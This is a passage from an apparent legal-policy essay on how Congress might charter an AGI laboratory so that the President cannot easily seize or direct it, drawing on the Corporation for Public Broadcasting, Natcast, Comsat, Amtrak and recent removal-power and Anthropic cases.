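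The department could order a training run as it orders any other work. The universities could argue about the risks and propose a different plan, but the contracting officer could impose the department's plan. Contractors must normally keep working while a dispute is pending, so the universities could not stop the training just by filing a claim.

The department would have even more control over deployment. Procurement rules bar contractors from commanding military forces or deciding agency policy. If Congress gave the universities a final veto over the government's use of the model, the veto would conflict with the private nondelegation rule, which requires agency supervision. That supervision would return the decision to someone the President can dismiss.

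The safety officer in the earlier example, who refuses to approve a model for military use within the week, could have a safer job at a contractor's laboratory than under the example charter. The universities could promise in an employment contract to dismiss the officer only for cause, and Article II would not limit that promise because the officer would work for a private employer. But if the weights were on government computers, the President would have little reason to remove the officer. The Secretary could have someone copy the weights for the armed forces, and the refusal would count only as advice.

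The universities could refuse to take part. A contractor that defies a valid order risks losing its contract, but it can also decline to renew. AT&T, which had run Sandia National Laboratories since 1949, announced in 1992 that it would leave, and Martin Marietta took over the next year. Sandia kept the same buildings and most of the same people. If the universities resigned, they would embarrass the President and perhaps delay the project, but the government would still have the model.

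### The independence scientists have had

Scientists at these laboratories have often disagreed with the government and kept their jobs. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the University of Chicago's Manhattan Project laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly announced terms of surrender. The signers were free to object, but the Army controlled the bomb. General Groves's office held on to the petition, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing.

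Laboratory directors have sometimes had more influence. President Carter wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, both University of California employees at the time, met him and argued that the United States needed to keep testing. Carter's position weakened, and Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later took credit for changing his mind. Agnew may have exaggerated, because senior military officers also opposed the ban. The directors were unelected, though people who trust expert judgment may admire their frankness. Their laboratories also relied on weapons work, and an AGI contractor whose budget depended on ever larger training runs would have a similar interest in recommending the next one.

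Congress has since protected this kind of advice by law. Each year the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories assess the condition of the warheads and judge whether the country needs to resume testing. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must forward the directors' reports to the President without changes, and the President must send them to Congress. A similar rule would let the director of an AGI laboratory warn elected officials without an appointee softening the text.

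But the scientists' main protection has been the government's need for them. Few people could design a warhead, and a President who drove them away could not quickly replace them. An AGI laboratory's researchers would have the same advantage during development, and better outside offers than physicists had in 1945. They would lose much of that advantage if they succeeded, because a model that could do their work would let the department train and operate its successors with far fewer researchers.

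## Would a private nonprofit chartered by Congress be freer?

A chartered nonprofit would be freer than a government corporation if the President appointed only a minority of its directors. But it could then use governmental power only if a federal agency supervised it, and the President can direct that agency. Congress could also take away its money, as it did to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 2025.

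### How Congress tried to protect the CPB

Congress wanted to pay for public television and radio without letting politicians choose the programs. The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 therefore had the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) distribute the money. The CPB's first directors incorporated it in March 1968 under District of Columbia nonprofit law. The act declared the CPB private, stated that its directors were not government officers, and barred it from owning stations or producing programs. The act also set a formula for the grants, which left the directors few chances to reward or punish a broadcaster.

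The act also has a clause about federal control. In *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump* (2025), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read it as forbidding any federal agency, officer or employee to direct, supervise or control the CPB. The wording, quoted more fully in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ross* (2025), is a little weaker, providing that nothing in the act shall be deemed "to authorize" such control. A President could answer that the authority comes from Article II and not from the act, so an outright ban would be better in an AGI charter.

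The board was the weaker part of the design. The President appointed all nine directors, with the Senate's consent, for six-year terms, and no more than five could belong to one party. The act had no rule on whether the President could dismiss them. Its only provision for losing a seat covered directors who missed more than half of a year's meetings.

### Three emails

By April 2025 the board had five members and four vacancies. On April 28 a White House personnel official emailed three of the five, Laura Ross, Thomas Rothman and Diane Kaplan, telling them that President Trump had ended their positions, effective immediately. The email gave no reason. The next day an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency asked the other two directors to meet about assigning a team to the CPB.

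The vacancies had made the board vulnerable. Three dismissals from a full board of nine would have left six directors, but here they removed a majority of those serving. A President can create the same weakness in any board by not nominating anyone, and there is no practical legal way to force a nomination.

The CPB and the three directors sued on April 29. They argued that the President had no power to dismiss anyone from a private corporation that Congress had protected from political interference.

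On June 8 Moss refused to block the dismissals. He didn't decide whether the CPB was part of the government, because he thought the directors had not shown they were likely to win even if it was private. The 1967 act subjects the CPB to the District's nonprofit law where the two are consistent. Under that law, whoever appoints a director may dismiss that director with or without cause, unless the corporation's articles or bylaws provide otherwise. The President had appointed all three directors, and on April 28 neither the articles nor the bylaws mentioned dismissal.

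Ordinary corporate law can therefore give a President the same power over a private board that Article II gives over a public one. The CPB's private status made no difference to the dismissals, although designers of a shield tend to treat private status as the difficult part and assume that independence will follow.

The directors replied that a power of dismissal contradicts the clause against federal control. Moss assumed, "as seems likely", that Congress meant to stop the President from directing the CPB. But Congress had also let the President choose the directors, which always gives him some influence, and Moss did not think the two provisions were irreconcilable. The CPB could have protected its directors at any time by changing its bylaws. The President also could not replace anyone without the Senate's consent, so dismissals alone would not change the board's policies.

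Moss also found that the CPB could keep working. Its quorum was a majority of the directors then in office, so two people were enough. If fewer than three presidential appointees remained, the bylaws let former directors fill in, starting with the most recent. By contrast, the Tennessee Valley Authority's fixed quorum had left its board unable to act that same spring.

An AGI charter could borrow both rules, but the quorum rule is risky. If a President had two allies on a board of nine and dismissed the other seven, a fixed quorum of five would leave the board unable to act, while the CPB's rule would give the two allies control of the corporation the same day. Recalling former directors is safer because the President cannot choose which of them return.

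### A bylaw against the President

The CPB's board changed its bylaws on May 15, the day after the court hearing, so that nobody, "including the President of the United States," could remove a director without the votes of two thirds of the others. Moss thought the new bylaw would very likely prevent further dismissals. But it came 17 days after the first three, too late to protect those directors, and he remarked that until recently the CPB had "not vigorously protected its own independence."

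The Corporation for Public Broadcasting treated the ruling as a victory. Its press release, *Court Recognizes CPB's Independence; Board Members Remain* (2025), quoted Moss on Congress's intention to keep the President from directing the corporation, but left out that he was only assuming this. The release declared that the three were still directors, and they kept voting.

On July 15 the Department of Justice sued to oust them through quo warranto, an old type of lawsuit that tests a person's right to hold an office. The department argued that the CPB was part of the government under the Lebron test, since Congress had authorized it by a special statute for public purposes and the President appointed the entire board.

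In its complaint, the department also argued that the vote on the bylaw was void because directors Trump had dismissed took part. Four directors had voted for it and one was absent, so at least two of the four were people he had dismissed. The department added that the District's law could not help the CPB anyway, because the 1967 act has the President appoint directors and sets no limit on dismissals, which already let him dismiss them.

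The department had the better argument on the CPB's status. Congress only authorized the corporation, and the first directors created it, but a court concerned with practical reality would probably not care who filed the incorporation papers. If the CPB was governmental and its directors exercised executive power, the bylaw would have no force after Trump v. Slaughter, because a board cannot give itself a protection that Congress could not give it. The CPB might have replied that it exercised no executive power because it only followed a funding formula. That argument would be difficult to make under Buckley v. Valeo, which counted deciding who gets public funds as executive work.

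The same bylaw could be valuable in a corporation that really was private. On a board of nine, removing a director would take six of the other eight votes. If the President had appointed four directors and wanted to remove one, the other three would need the votes of three directors appointed by someone else. Congress could put the rule in the charter from the start, so that the corporation would not have to adopt it during a lawsuit.

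### The loss of its money

Congress had been funding the CPB well in advance. In 2024, for example, it appropriated $535 million for fiscal year 2026. Advance funding lets a broadcaster worry less about its next budget when it offends someone. But a later Congress can cancel money that has not yet been paid out. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress passed the Rescissions Act, which canceled about $1.1 billion for 2026 and 2027. When a President proposes such cuts, the Senate can use a special procedure to approve them by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in practice.

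On August 1 the CPB announced that it would close, and most of its employees left at the end of September. The *Joint Status Report* by Lipchitz, Anderson and Newman (2026), lawyers for the two sides, says the directors voted unanimously on December 10 to dissolve it. But MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) dates the vote to January 5, and reports that the directors preferred closing the CPB to keeping it as a shell.

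Ross and Rothman had dropped their claims during the summer. Kaplan, the last of the three still suing, resigned from the board on January 4, 2026, and both sides told Moss that nothing was left to decide. Moss dismissed the case as moot on January 14, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump*.

The President never had to prove in court that he could control the CPB. Even if the directors had won completely, they would have been running an organization with almost no income. The organizations it supported were better placed because they had other income. The Public Broadcasting Service (PBS) got 16% of its 2025 budget directly from the CPB and 61% from its member stations' dues, although some stations paid their dues with CPB grants. An AGI corporation that earned money by selling access to its models would likewise be harder to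 close.

An AGI corporation would also leave much more behind if it closed than the Corporation for Public Broadcasting did, which spent its last months mostly on final payments and contracts for music rights. A bankrupt AGI corporation would own a trained model, and its charter would have to name a recipient for it. If the recipient were an executive agency, a President could obtain the model by persuading Congress to cut off the corporation's funding.

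### Pressure short of dismissal

While the CPB was fighting the dismissals, National Public Radio (NPR) accused it of giving in to the President. On May 1, 2025, Trump had ordered the CPB and all federal agencies to stop funding NPR and PBS. NPR managed the satellite system that distributes public radio programs. The CPB held federal money for that system and planned to give it to a new organization instead. In a court brief, NPR (2025) argued that the CPB had acted mainly because of political pressure and retaliation, and that the First Amendment applied to it. After Moss tentatively agreed with NPR, the CPB settled and agreed to pay NPR more than $35 million.

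If NPR was right, a board that fights to keep its own seats can still be timid about other matters. The episode also makes it harder for the CPB's defenders to treat it as fully private, because NPR, which depended on it, wanted it to have the duties of a government body.

NPR's own private status helped it in court. In *National Public Radio v. Trump*, issued on March 31, 2026, Judge Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Trump's order violated the First Amendment. The government may fund its own views and set neutral conditions for grants, but it may not bar two organizations from every federal program because the President dislikes what they broadcast. By then the CPB no longer existed, so the judgment applied only to federal agencies.

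A private AGI nonprofit could rely on this reasoning if agencies cut it off for publishing a warning about a model. A government corporation probably could not, because the First Amendment does not protect parts of the government from one another. Neither could use the ruling to make Congress fund it.

### Comsat and the minority board

The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, is a better precedent for a shield. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress authorized it in 1962 as a publicly traded company to develop a commercial satellite system. The President appointed only three of its 15 directors. Communications companies that had bought shares elected six, and the remaining shareholders elected the other six.

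Comsat therefore falls outside the Lebron test, which requires the government to have permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors. Even if a President had replaced all three government directors, the new ones would have needed five other votes to win a decision.

The executive branch kept some control over Comsat. The 1962 act had the President supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated it. Congress left ownership and daily business to Comsat and kept diplomacy and regulation for officials. That division would suit an AGI corporation too, but it would not let the shielded board make the governmental decisions.

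Suppose Congress let the President fill only four of the nine seats in the example charter, and the universities and academies fill the other five. If the courts accepted the corporation as private, the Appointments Clause would no longer prevent the universities and academies from filling their seats. Congress could also give all nine directors for-cause protection, because they would not be officers exercising executive power. The chief executive and the safety officer would be private employees, so it would not matter how many layers of for-cause protection they had.

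The safety officer who refuses to approve a model for military use would be in a much stronger position. Even if the President could dismiss four directors, the other five would be a quorum and could support the officer. The corporation would be declining to supply a customer, as private companies ordinarily may.

The charter would have to address dismissal carefully because of the rule under which the CPB's directors lost. If the charter omitted the subject and the corporation was subject to the District's law, the President could dismiss the four presidential directors at will, and each university could dismiss the director it chose. The President could not dismiss the five outside directors but could press the universities to replace them, because most research universities depend heavily on federal grants. The outside directors would therefore need protection from the universities as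 well.

The comparison with Comsat has limits. Investors paid for Comsat, and the government named only a fifth of its board. The revised AGI corporation would depend on federal money, and the President would name four ninths of its board, so a court could more easily find that the government controlled it.

There is also a democratic objection to the design, because voters could influence the five controlling directors only by persuading Congress to amend the charter or cut the funds. Comsat's directors at least answered to shareholders, while a professor appointed by an academy of scientists might answer to nobody in particular. People who think the President should command an AGI project will regard that as a defect, even if the design is lawful.

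### What a private body may not do

A private nonprofit would face its own constitutional limit, the private nondelegation rule. The rule comes mainly from Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), which concerned a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power went to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the people they governed. Congress then rewrote the law so that coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission had to approve them and could change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940.

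A recent dispute about horse racing shows how much supervision a court may demand. In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit write national safety and anti-doping rules for the sport. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reject a rule that was inconsistent with the statute, but not one it merely thought unwise. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that this gave the FTC too little control. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules itself, and in 2023 the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law. When Congress amended the law, FTC commissioners could be removed only for cause. Since Slaughter the President can dismiss them without cause, so officials under presidential control now have the final say over the nonprofit's rules.

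The Supreme Court returned to the subject in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit administers the fund and projects how much money the fund will need, and the FCC sets the rate that companies must pay. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given too much power to the FCC, and that the FCC had passed power to the nonprofit.

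The Court rejected both arguments 6 to 3. It accepted the private administrator because the FCC was in control "in every way that matters to the constitutional inquiry," as quoted in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). The FCC appoints the administrator's board, bars the administrator from making policy, and requires it to follow the FCC's rules and instructions.

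Those facts make a private administrator lawful, but they also make it a poor shield against presidential control. An AGI corporation on the same terms could calculate, test and recommend. But an agency would choose its directors and could overrule its decisions, so the President could direct the corporation through the agency.

### Natcast

The opinion that quotes Consumers' Research is about Natcast, a nonprofit that is the closest recent example of a federally funded technology center under a new private corporation. Natcast failed largely because officials set it up without asking Congress.

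The CHIPS Act, a law to revive American semiconductor manufacturing, required the Commerce Department to establish a national semiconductor research center. The center was to operate as a consortium of public and private members, but the act did not mention a new corporation. According to Work Shift, a news site about jobs and training, industry leaders wanted the center to be seen as a "neutral, trusted, and science-driven player." In April 2023 the department announced that it expected an independent nonprofit to run the center.

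The department appointed a five-member selection committee, which chose the trustees who would form the nonprofit. The department then gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with ready-made bylaws, a certificate of incorporation to file in Delaware, and drafts of more than a dozen internal policies. The trustees followed most of the guidebook and incorporated the nonprofit in October 2023. One of them had recently been a senior adviser to the Secretary of Commerce and had helped choose members of the selection committee in that job.

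The Department of Commerce then announced a long-term award to Natcast of up to $6.3 billion, and the agreement that the outgoing administration signed on January 16, 2025, allowed for up to $7.4 billion. Officials also left out the usual clause that lets the government end a contract for its own convenience, according to a statement from the Department of Commerce under the next administration. The agreement would let the government withdraw only in narrow circumstances, which in effect gave Natcast contractual protection.

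The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, got around it in August 2025 by declaring the entire agreement void. The department's standards institute took over the center immediately. Lutnick called Natcast a "slush fund" for friends of the previous administration.

### The Government Corporation Control Act

Lutnick's legal ground was the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets an agency establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a federal law specifically authorizes it. Before 1945, agencies set up corporations under state law to carry out federal work. This practice hid large sums from Congress and made parts of the federal government subject to the states that had chartered them.

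The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law, gave the Commerce Department its conclusion orally on August 20 and in writing on September 2. It first looked for specific authorization to create a corporation and found none. It concluded that a general power to sign contracts or form a consortium was not enough. It reasoned that Congress knew how to authorize a corporation, since the same body of legislation told the Secretary of Energy to establish a nonprofit foundation.

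The office then asked whether the department had established Natcast, even though the trustees had signed the papers. It considered the trustees' connections with the department, how far the department had supported the project, and whether the department had influenced the founding documents. Each factor suggested that the department had established Natcast. The office contrasted Natcast with a company that had signed an agreement with NASA. Private investors had founded that company without NASA's encouragement, and NASA had no part in writing its bylaws.

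Finally, the office concluded that Natcast acted as an agency, based on who had created it, the federal purpose of its work and its almost complete dependence on federal money. Government control, the last factor, was weaker because the department appointed none of the trustees and Natcast had great freedom in spending, but the office thought the other factors outweighed this. It even suggested that a lack of control could make the problem worse, since Congress in 1945 had worried about private corporations spending federal money without oversight.

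The opinion is the executive branch's own view, and no court appears to have tested it. It also reversed the office's informal advice to the department under the previous administration, which was that Natcast was probably lawful but that the question was close and the legal risk large. That advice relied on a 2006 opinion about a foundation funded by a trade settlement with Canada. In 2006 the office thought that an agency probably does not establish a corporation merely by choosing the people who will choose its directors. In 2025 it rejected that passage as mistaken and unnecessary to the 2006 decision.

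In its public reply, a letter to the center's members, Natcast (2025) stressed how closely the department had watched it but did not address the statute. Natcast said that officials reviewed its programs weekly, monthly and quarterly, approved its budget and had to approve the release of money for major projects. It had also submitted 119 milestones and other deliverables, it said, and an independent auditor had approved its accounts.

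In Natcast's defense, the committee and the trustees were private citizens whom the department had publicly declared independent, and the trustees could have rejected the specimen documents. If detailed advice makes an agency the founder, agencies will struggle to know how much help they may give a new nonprofit. Still, the guidebook and the former adviser's role make this a weak case for drawing the line in Natcast's favor.

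The department kept the center but changed how it spends money. According to AIP, the standards institute issued a broad invitation for semiconductor research proposals, which a senior official called "the primary mechanism" for the center's awards. Natcast lost its role and nearly all of the $7.4 billion it had expected. It had drawn only $50 million, and the office cited this as a reason not to worry about anyone who had relied on the advice the office had given earlier.

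An administration that wanted a shielded AGI nonprofit might be tempted to set one up without waiting for Congress, as the Commerce Department did in 2023, because Congress is slow and might refuse. The next President could then cancel the project without firing anyone or proving a breach of contract. Congress can remove this weakness with one sentence directing an official to establish the corporation. But that sentence would help satisfy the first condition of the Lebron test, creation by special law, so the drafters would have to rely on keeping the President's appointees in the minority on the board to avoid meeting the full test.

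### The dilemma in footnote 7

In footnote 7 of the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel described a dilemma that it did not need to resolve. If the Commerce Department kept significant control of Natcast, it might have "acquired" a corporation without permission. If the department did not keep that control, it might have violated the nondelegation doctrine by letting a private body do the government's work.

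Natcast's letter shows how hard it is to avoid both the charge that nobody supervised it and the charge that it was an arm of the department. Each weekly review and budget approval was a good answer to the first charge but also supported the second.

Congress can authorize the corporation by statute, but it cannot remove the constitutional requirement that a private corporation with governmental power have a supervisor. For a shielded AGI project, that supervisor would ordinarily be someone the President can dismiss. If the corporation has no supervisor, a court may strike down its powers.

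### Would a research-only charter escape?

A private corporation that did only research would avoid most of the dilemma, because the nondelegation rule applies only to governmental power. Universities spend billions of federal dollars on research that they largely direct themselves, and nobody regards this as delegation. An AGI nonprofit that trained models on its own computers and published its findings would be doing what private organizations already do.

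Natcast was a research organization too, yet the office thought it might have a delegation problem, probably because its job included deciding which other organizations received federal money. An AGI nonprofit should therefore spend its budget on its own work and leave grants to an agency. The CPB distributed public money for more than half a century without an agency supervising its decisions, but it had a formula to follow. Choosing which promising AI research to fund would require much more judgment.

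The hardest case is the safety officer's refusal. If the corporation owns the model and refuses to hand it over, it is exercising a private owner's right. But if a statute forbids the armed forces to use any AGI without the officer's certificate, a private employee is exercising authority over the government. The nondelegation rule would then require that a government official be able to overrule the officer, and the President could tell that official to do so.

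The first arrangement works only if the corporation owns the model, and federal funding could undermine that ownership. Under standard federal grant rules, an agency may obtain and use the data that its grant produced. If a court decided that a model's weights were data, an agency could demand a copy without overruling anyone. To prevent this, Congress would have to exempt the weights in the charter, but many members might refuse to fund an AGI that the United States had no right to use.

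## What could the President still do, and what could a charter do about it?

Even if the courts upheld every clause of an AGI charter, the President could leave board seats empty, press the chief executive to resign, regulate the corporation, buy a stake in it, or act before a court could rule. A charter can limit most of these tactics. The most useful clauses are those that bind any board, because they still apply after a President replaces the directors.

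### Empty seats and acting heads

President Trump's February 2025 order to shrink the Institute of Peace also covered two small government corporations that make development grants, the Inter-American Foundation and the U.S. African Development Foundation. At each, the President appoints the board with the Senate's consent, and the board chooses the chief executive, as under the example charter.

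Officials told Sara Aviel, the Inter-American Foundation's chief executive, that they would replace the board if it opposed laying off most of the staff, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aviel v. Gor*. Trump soon dismissed the directors, who had no for-cause protection, and Aviel received an email saying she had lost her job too. Trump then named Pete Marocco, an official at the foreign aid agency USAID, as acting chair of both foundations. Marocco made himself chief executive of each, canceled nearly all the grants or contracts and removed most of the staff.

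Aviel sued, and within three weeks a judge ordered the government to treat her as chief executive. In June an appeals court refused, 2–1, to suspend that order (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Sara Aviel v. Sergio Gor* (2025)). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the power to dismiss an officer ordinarily belongs to whoever appoints that officer, here the board. Marocco could not dismiss Aviel either, because the directors are principal officers and the Senate had not confirmed him. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act does not cover such boards. The government argued that the President's duty to see the laws faithfully executed includes an inherent power to name acting directors, but Katsas thought this unlikely. Aviel won a final judgment in August, and the government dropped its appeal.

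A President who empties a board therefore cannot simply fill it with acting directors. In March 2026 another judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, reached a similar result in *Widakuswara v. Lake* about the acting head of the government's international broadcaster.

AGI might be an exception. In a footnote, Katsas mentioned an older suggestion that a President might have an inherent power to fill an office temporarily in an emergency. Nobody claimed an emergency at a foundation that makes development grants, but a President would very likely claim one if an empty board were preventing the armed forces from using an AGI model in a crisis. A charter could weaken that claim by providing for temporary directors who could pay the staff and keep the models secure but could not approve a release.

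Judge Neomi Rao argued in dissent that a President must be able to remove a lower official directly when nobody else can supervise or dismiss that official. Aviel was in that position once the directors had gone, and she refused to carry out the President's plans. *Slaughter* has since strengthened Rao's argument, which would be more persuasive about an AGI laboratory than about a small foundation. A charter should therefore bar the chief executive from releasing or transferring a model while the board lacks a quorum. The President would then gain less by dismissing the executive, and an unsupervised executive could do less harm.

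A President can also leave seats vacant by nominating nobody. At Amtrak, a director's term may continue until a successor takes over, according to Amtrak's *National Railroad Passenger Corporation Board of Directors*. A similar clause would keep an AGI board from shrinking as terms expired. But it would not protect directors from dismissal, and it would let a President keep friendly directors for years without seeking Senate confirmation again.

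### A resignation at Amtrak

Stephen Gardner, Amtrak's chief executive, resigned on March 19, 2025, saying he wanted Amtrak to keep "the full faith and confidence of this administration." Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump had requested the resignation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amtrak CEO abruptly resigns from the nation’s passenger railroad* (2025). Shepardson reported that a White House official also told Reuters that Gardner had been asked to leave. Amtrak declined to comment.

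In theory the decision belonged to Amtrak's board, as Streetsblog USA's *Amtrak CEO’s Ouster Makes the Grassroots Fight for Rail More Urgent* (2025) pointed out. The board did not object publicly and said it looked forward to working with Trump. Roger Harris then ran the railroad for a little over a year. When he announced his departure, effective July 31, 2026, the board was still looking for a permanent chief executive, according to Railfan & Railroad's *Amtrak President to Step Down*.

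For-cause protection would not have helped Gardner, because nobody dismissed him. A resignation also leaves a court with nothing to review. An AGI corporation's chief executive could face the same choice, since the project would need the administration's goodwill for money, electricity and permits. An executive who cared about the project might decide that resigning was the best way to protect it.

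A charter can make this kind of pressure more visible. It could require the corporation to record every White House contact about a particular model or employee and send the record to Congress. But a President might claim that these conversations are privileged, and an aide could pass the message through a friend. A better clause would reduce what the President gains from a resignation, for example by barring a new chief executive or safety officer from approving any release for their first 60 days.

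### Regulation as leverage

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of advanced AI models before their release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department used export control laws to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone.

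The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The government did not publish its export control order concerning Anthropic (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Export controls normally restrict transfers of sensitive technology, but officials applied them here for the first time to the mere use of an AI model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Rozenshtein still thought the order was legally plausible (Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*). The main export control statute also exempts such orders from most review under the Administrative Procedure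 Act.

The White House described the ban as "a last resort," and the administration lifted it after a few weeks, according to CEPA, a think tank. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

A similar order could lock an AGI corporation's foreign researchers out of the model they were building. It would not directly help a President who wanted to use the model, because export controls cannot compel the corporation to hand anything over. But the President could offer to lift the order in return for cooperation.

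Anthropic's other dispute with the government resembles the safety officer's refusal more closely. The company had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin wrote that nothing in the statute let the government treat an American company as a potential saboteur because it had voiced disagreement. But on September 25 an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

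That reasoning is a problem for a shielded AGI board, which would want this kind of influence. The board could answer the objection by giving the Pentagon a fixed copy of the model and retaining no access to that copy, but the board would then lose its last means of control. A government corporation would also have a weaker case than Anthropic, because Anthropic could claim that officials were punishing its speech.

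Congress could exempt the corporation from export controls, though few members would vote to let an AGI go abroad unsupervised. Under a narrower clause, an agency could restrict the model only by written order. The order would have to give reasons, go to Congress at once, and expire after 30 days unless the agency persuaded a court to extend it.

### The President as shareholder

In August 2025, shortly after Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, the government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, which made it the largest shareholder. It paid with money it had already committed to Intel under existing programs. Congress had not authorized the purchase, and the agreement set no date for selling the shares.

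The law review article *The Shareholder President* describes a hypothetical case in which the government owns part of a chemical company that may have hidden evidence that its main product causes cancer. The President tells the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission to drop an investigation of the company or be fired, because a fall in the share price would hurt the President's reelection campaign. The danger comes from combining ownership with control of the regulators. *Slaughter*, which came after the article, makes that combination easier.

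If a private AGI corporation depended on federal money, a President could likewise delay payment until it issued shares to the government. If those shares carried enough votes, the government could elect most of the directors, which might turn the corporation into a government body. Organizing it as a nonprofit without shares would prevent this. Otherwise, the charter could forbid the corporation to issue voting shares in exchange for appropriated money without a new act of Congress. Neither measure would stop the government from buying stakes in the companies that supply the corporation's chips.

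A charter cannot prevent a later Congress from cutting off funding, as Congress did to public broadcasting in 2025. A President could deny directors the secret information they need to judge a model, unless the charter gave them a statutory right to see it.

### Acting before the courts can

In August 2025 the Surface Transportation Board had two Democratic and two Republican members and was about to consider the largest railroad merger ever proposed. Trump dismissed one of the Democrats, Robert Primus, to break the tie, according to *Trump fires Democratic member from transportation board* (Funk, 2025). A lawsuit takes months, so a President who dismisses someone just before a vote may win the vote even if a court later rules the dismissal illegal.

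An early court order can prevent this, but in 2025 the Supreme Court suspended several such orders. After Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, a trial judge reinstated her and the full D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ruling. The Supreme Court suspended it in May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*. The Congressional Research Service describes the Supreme Court's order as an early sign that the 1935 precedent might no longer protect boards like hers. The justices also thought it riskier to let a dismissed official keep using executive power than to keep a wrongly dismissed one out of office. That September, they also suspended an order reinstating Rebecca Slaughter.

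Lisa Cook stayed at the Federal Reserve throughout her case. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that courts have no power to reinstate an official while a lawsuit continues. It held that courts could historically protect "the actual incumbents of an office" if their claims were likely to succeed. Directors of an AGI corporation with executive power would be in Wilcox's position, because after *Slaughter* they would probably lose. A safety officer with valid for-cause protection would be more likely to stay in office during a lawsuit, as Cook did. The charter could delay any dismissal of the officer until a court has had two weeks to consider it.

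The African Development Foundation's case shows how long the slower route can take. After Trump dismissed the directors, they chose Ward Brehm as the foundation's president, and he sued to keep the job. Judge Richard Leon refused him an emergency order in March 2025 because losing a job is not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brehm v. Marocco*. In June, Leon decided the whole case against Brehm because directors who had lawfully lost their seats could not appoint anyone.

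A Zambian consulting firm that depended on the foundation for all its funding did better, winning an order on July 1 that stopped Marocco from acting as chair, though the foundation needed months to put it into effect. In November, Leon narrowed the order to protect only the firm's own grant, because the Supreme Court had recently limited orders that protect people who have not sued. Marocco then again claimed to be the foundation's president and cut the staff off from their offices, computers and payment systems.

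On March 13, 2026, Leon held that Marocco's appointment was unlawful and that everything he had done in the two posts was void (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco* (2026)). Miolene (2026) reported in *US African Development Foundation wins case against Trump admin* that employees expected to return to their offices the next week for the first time in months. In April the firm went back to court to enforce the ruling, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco*.

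A year is a long time in AI development. The government's confrontation with Anthropic over the two models lasted 19 days. A judge can void the cancellation of a grant and order the government to restore the staff's passwords, but can't be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights, or undo an attack that the armed forces have already carried out with the model. If the new managers had retrained the model in the meantime, the old board might regain control only after the laboratory's most important decisions had been made.

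An AGI charter therefore needs rules that hold a decision back until someone can challenge it.

### Safeguards that do not depend on who can be fired

Three days after *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service suggested several ways for Congress to limit a President's influence over a board. Congress could set a quorum, require a supermajority for important votes, use the Senate's power to reject nominees, and add procedural duties. The Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about the procedures agencies must follow. But the service warned that these measures could slow an agency or stop it from acting at all.

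**Quorums.** A quorum protects the public only if nothing dangerous can happen without a vote. The charter should bar any transfer of a model until the board approves it. If it instead allowed transfers unless the board objected, a President could get the model by removing the board's members.

**Supermajority votes.** Dismissing Primus from the Surface Transportation Board turned a 2–2 tie into a possible 2–1 majority, but it would have gained nothing if the law had required three votes. The example charter could require seven votes out of nine seats to release a model, counting empty seats as votes against. If no party could hold more than five seats, a release would need at least two votes from outside the President's party. A President could still look for compliant nominees in the other party, and the Senate might confirm them.

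A small group, or even one officer, should be able to stop a training run or withdraw a dangerous model immediately, so the same rule should not apply to those actions.

**Senate consent.** Senate confirmation delays new directors, though much less if the Senate supports the President. Letting the board keep appointing the chief executive and the safety officer is probably safer than requiring confirmation for them too. If confirmation meant that the President appointed them, the President could also gain the power to dismiss them, because Katsas's reasoning in Aviel's case ties the power to dismiss to the power to appoint.

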